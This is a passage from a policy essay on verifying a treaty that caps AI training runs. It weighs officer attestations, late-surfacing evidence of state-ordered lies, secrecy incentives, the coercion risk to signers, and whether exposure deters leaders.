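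The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, reported that all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If they are right, proof in 2032 that a minister had ordered a false attestation in 2027 would come after the events the treaty was supposed to prevent.

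Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. On their view, governments in 2032 might still have important decisions to make about the use of a secretly trained model, but the model would already exist and the state could have copied it many times.

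A treaty that capped training would deliberately slow AI development, so forecasts that don't account for a slowdown would no longer apply directly. The slowdown would give the verifier more time only if every state complied. A state that secretly ignored the cap could continue at close to the forecast pace while its rivals slowed down, and each year's delay in exposing it would then do more harm.

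Baker argues that harmful cheating becomes much more likely if states cannot catch violators quickly. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He calls for monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated consequences such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Leaked orders cannot warn states of a violation at close to the speeds in the table.

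An officer who refused to sign an attestation, or resigned the week before the deadline, could provide a faster warning. A treaty could require officers to attest every three months that their firm is not running or preparing a forbidden training run. A state would then have to order the lie while inspectors could still stop the training, whereas an annual attestation might come months after it had finished.

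### What late evidence can still do

Late evidence can support sanctions on individuals. In 2017 Congress asked for a report on possible sanctions against Russians "responsible for ordering or facilitating" the INF violation, according to the Congressional Research Service. An authenticated order would identify such people better than a missile test can. Sanctions on whole countries are less precisely targeted when the evidence is old. The American sanctions law named after Caesar, the Syrian photographer, came almost six years after the prosecutors' report on his photographs. Congress repealed it in December 2025, about a year after Assad's government fell.

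Courts can wait longer than diplomats to act on evidence. A German court convicted a former Syrian intelligence officer of crimes against humanity in 2022, after hearing evidence based on Caesar's photographs. That year the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm done between 1998 and 2003. Compensation for an AI treaty violation would be harder to calculate, since the main loss might be a strategic lead.

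Old evidence may be most useful when a government proposes a new agreement. If its current defence minister once scripted a false declaration, other parties should ask for much stricter checks or refuse to rely on that ministry's reports. The evidence becomes less relevant as the people involved leave office. For example, the Soviet-era talking points published in 2009 revealed little about whether Russia's government was honest that year.

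Exposure can also make a collective response legitimate without making it effective. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that inspectors legitimised a global response by exposing North Korea's violations, though this could not stop the country from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building weapons. Iklé expected little from public anger alone, observing that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". A written order can at least remind people of what happened, whereas it will be hard by 2032 to interest anyone in a disputed estimate of how much computation a firm used in 2027.

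### Reasons to keep an exposed lie quiet

A government that has lied can still correct the record without admitting the lie if nobody has proved intent. It can announce an accounting error, surrender the model and accept more inspections. Once an order to lie is published, the government can no longer claim it made an error. Its leader then has to admit deceiving other countries or call the document a forgery, and a leader who fears losing office will probably call it a forgery.

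Research on secrecy explains why states sometimes protect their rivals in this way. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions in the Korean War. American leaders knew but kept quiet because publicity would have increased pressure to widen the war. He and Allison Carnegie argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations can also lead other states to conclude that cheating is common and start cheating too. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) adds that governments withhold evidence to protect the sources and methods that produced it.

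The 9M729 dispute fits the last explanation well. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to work out how the United States had detected the violation. According to The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018), the United States made its accusation public four years before it disclosed exactly what Russia had done. A leaked order would often be more sensitive than satellite data, because only a few people could have supplied it.

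A treaty could let the verifier show an authenticated order privately to the accused government and a few other parties. If the government surrendered the model and opened its sites within, say, 30 days, the verifier would keep the order sealed. But 30 days is enough time to copy a model and look for the informant, so this arrangement would work best if inspectors secured the data centre first and the informant had already left the country. It would also spare a cheater public exposure, so the parties should keep the right to use the order if the same government cheated again.

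### The moral objection

An attestation rule could produce evidence by exposing officers to coercion. Suppose an officer runs a firm's computing infrastructure and has never spoken to a minister. Because of the rule, an official visits her and tells her to sign a lie. If she refuses, she may lose her job, her passport or her freedom. If she signs, she breaks the treaty and becomes a witness whom her government has a reason to silence. The treaty's drafters foresaw this risk, and their case for the rule partly depends on it. They would be using her to collect evidence, mostly for the benefit of people in other countries.

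In the earlier illustration, officers signed falsely in 190 of the 200 cases where the state directed the violation. With five signers in each case, 950 officers lied under orders, and the rule exposed ten additional governments. That is 95 officers for each additional government exposed.

The state does the coercing and bears most of the blame, but people who design a rule are still partly responsible for harms they can foresee. Senior officers accept the duty along with a large salary, which is a convincing defense of the rule where they can resign safely, but much less so where resignation looks like disloyalty. Many signers would have been under pressure anyway, because a government that orders a forbidden run has to coerce or persuade the people who carry it out. An officer already involved may gain something from a treaty that offers her asylum and immunity, but the rule creates the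 danger for an officer who would otherwise have known nothing about the run.

The best reply is that if a secret model could endanger millions of people, it may be fair to ask some well-paid executives to accept a risk, as societies ask of soldiers and nuclear plant operators. But if the evidence usually arrives too late to change anything, the officers bear that risk for little benefit. Drafters who impose the rule therefore owe signers the protection of a defence of duress, a way to resign without giving reasons, and the yearly interview abroad. They should also limit the number of signers, even though more signers would mean more witnesses.

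### Whether exposure deters the leaders who give the order

A state that orders an officer to lie can protect the officer from punishment, but it may be unable to protect the minister who gave the order from foreign sanctions or from prosecution under a later government. If ministers expect such an order to become public, the rule could restore some deterrence by discouraging them from giving it.

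The historical evidence is discouraging. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four cases of violation: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Nothing deterred or prevented the violations, and only the radar dispute ended in peaceful compliance. Fear of detection and response restrained Germany and Iraq to some degree. The Soviet leadership expected the United States to find the radar and assumed the response would be acceptable. Koch and colleagues admit that they chose only cases of violation, so their study cannot show how many leaders considered cheating and decided against it.

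Exposing a state's plans before it acts can fail too. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how the Biden administration tried to deter or at least disrupt Russia's invasion of Ukraine by publicising the plans for it, but Russia invaded anyway. Publishing Caesar's photographs also did not stop Syrian officials from taking more.

A rough calculation suggests why a leader might not care. Suppose that, under the attestation rule, a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that an order to lie will surface after five years, and cares 10% less about a penalty for each year it is delayed. The penalty would then have to be about 17 times the gain from cheating to deter the leader. If the chance of exposure without the rule is 5%, the penalty would have to be about 34 times the gain. The rule therefore halves the penalty needed, but few penalties approach 17 times the value of a secret lead in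 AI. A leader who expects that lead to be decisive may also expect to be too powerful for anyone to punish.

The rule could have more effect on lower-ranking officials. A ministry lawyer gains much less than the minister from a forbidden model, may want to travel or work abroad, and will probably still be alive and employable when the documents become public. Personal sanctions that never expire, written into the treaty in advance, would be a serious threat to the lawyer. The lawyer might ask for the instruction in writing, and a minister who did not want to sign it might drop the plan.

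Perhaps more often, the minister would find a more obliging lawyer, give the order orally, or choose signers who knew nothing about the run. Leaders who fear exposure can change how they cheat instead of stopping, so the treaty has to make those alternatives difficult too. Rules on who must sign and what inquiries they must make first would therefore deter the minister as much as the penalty itself.
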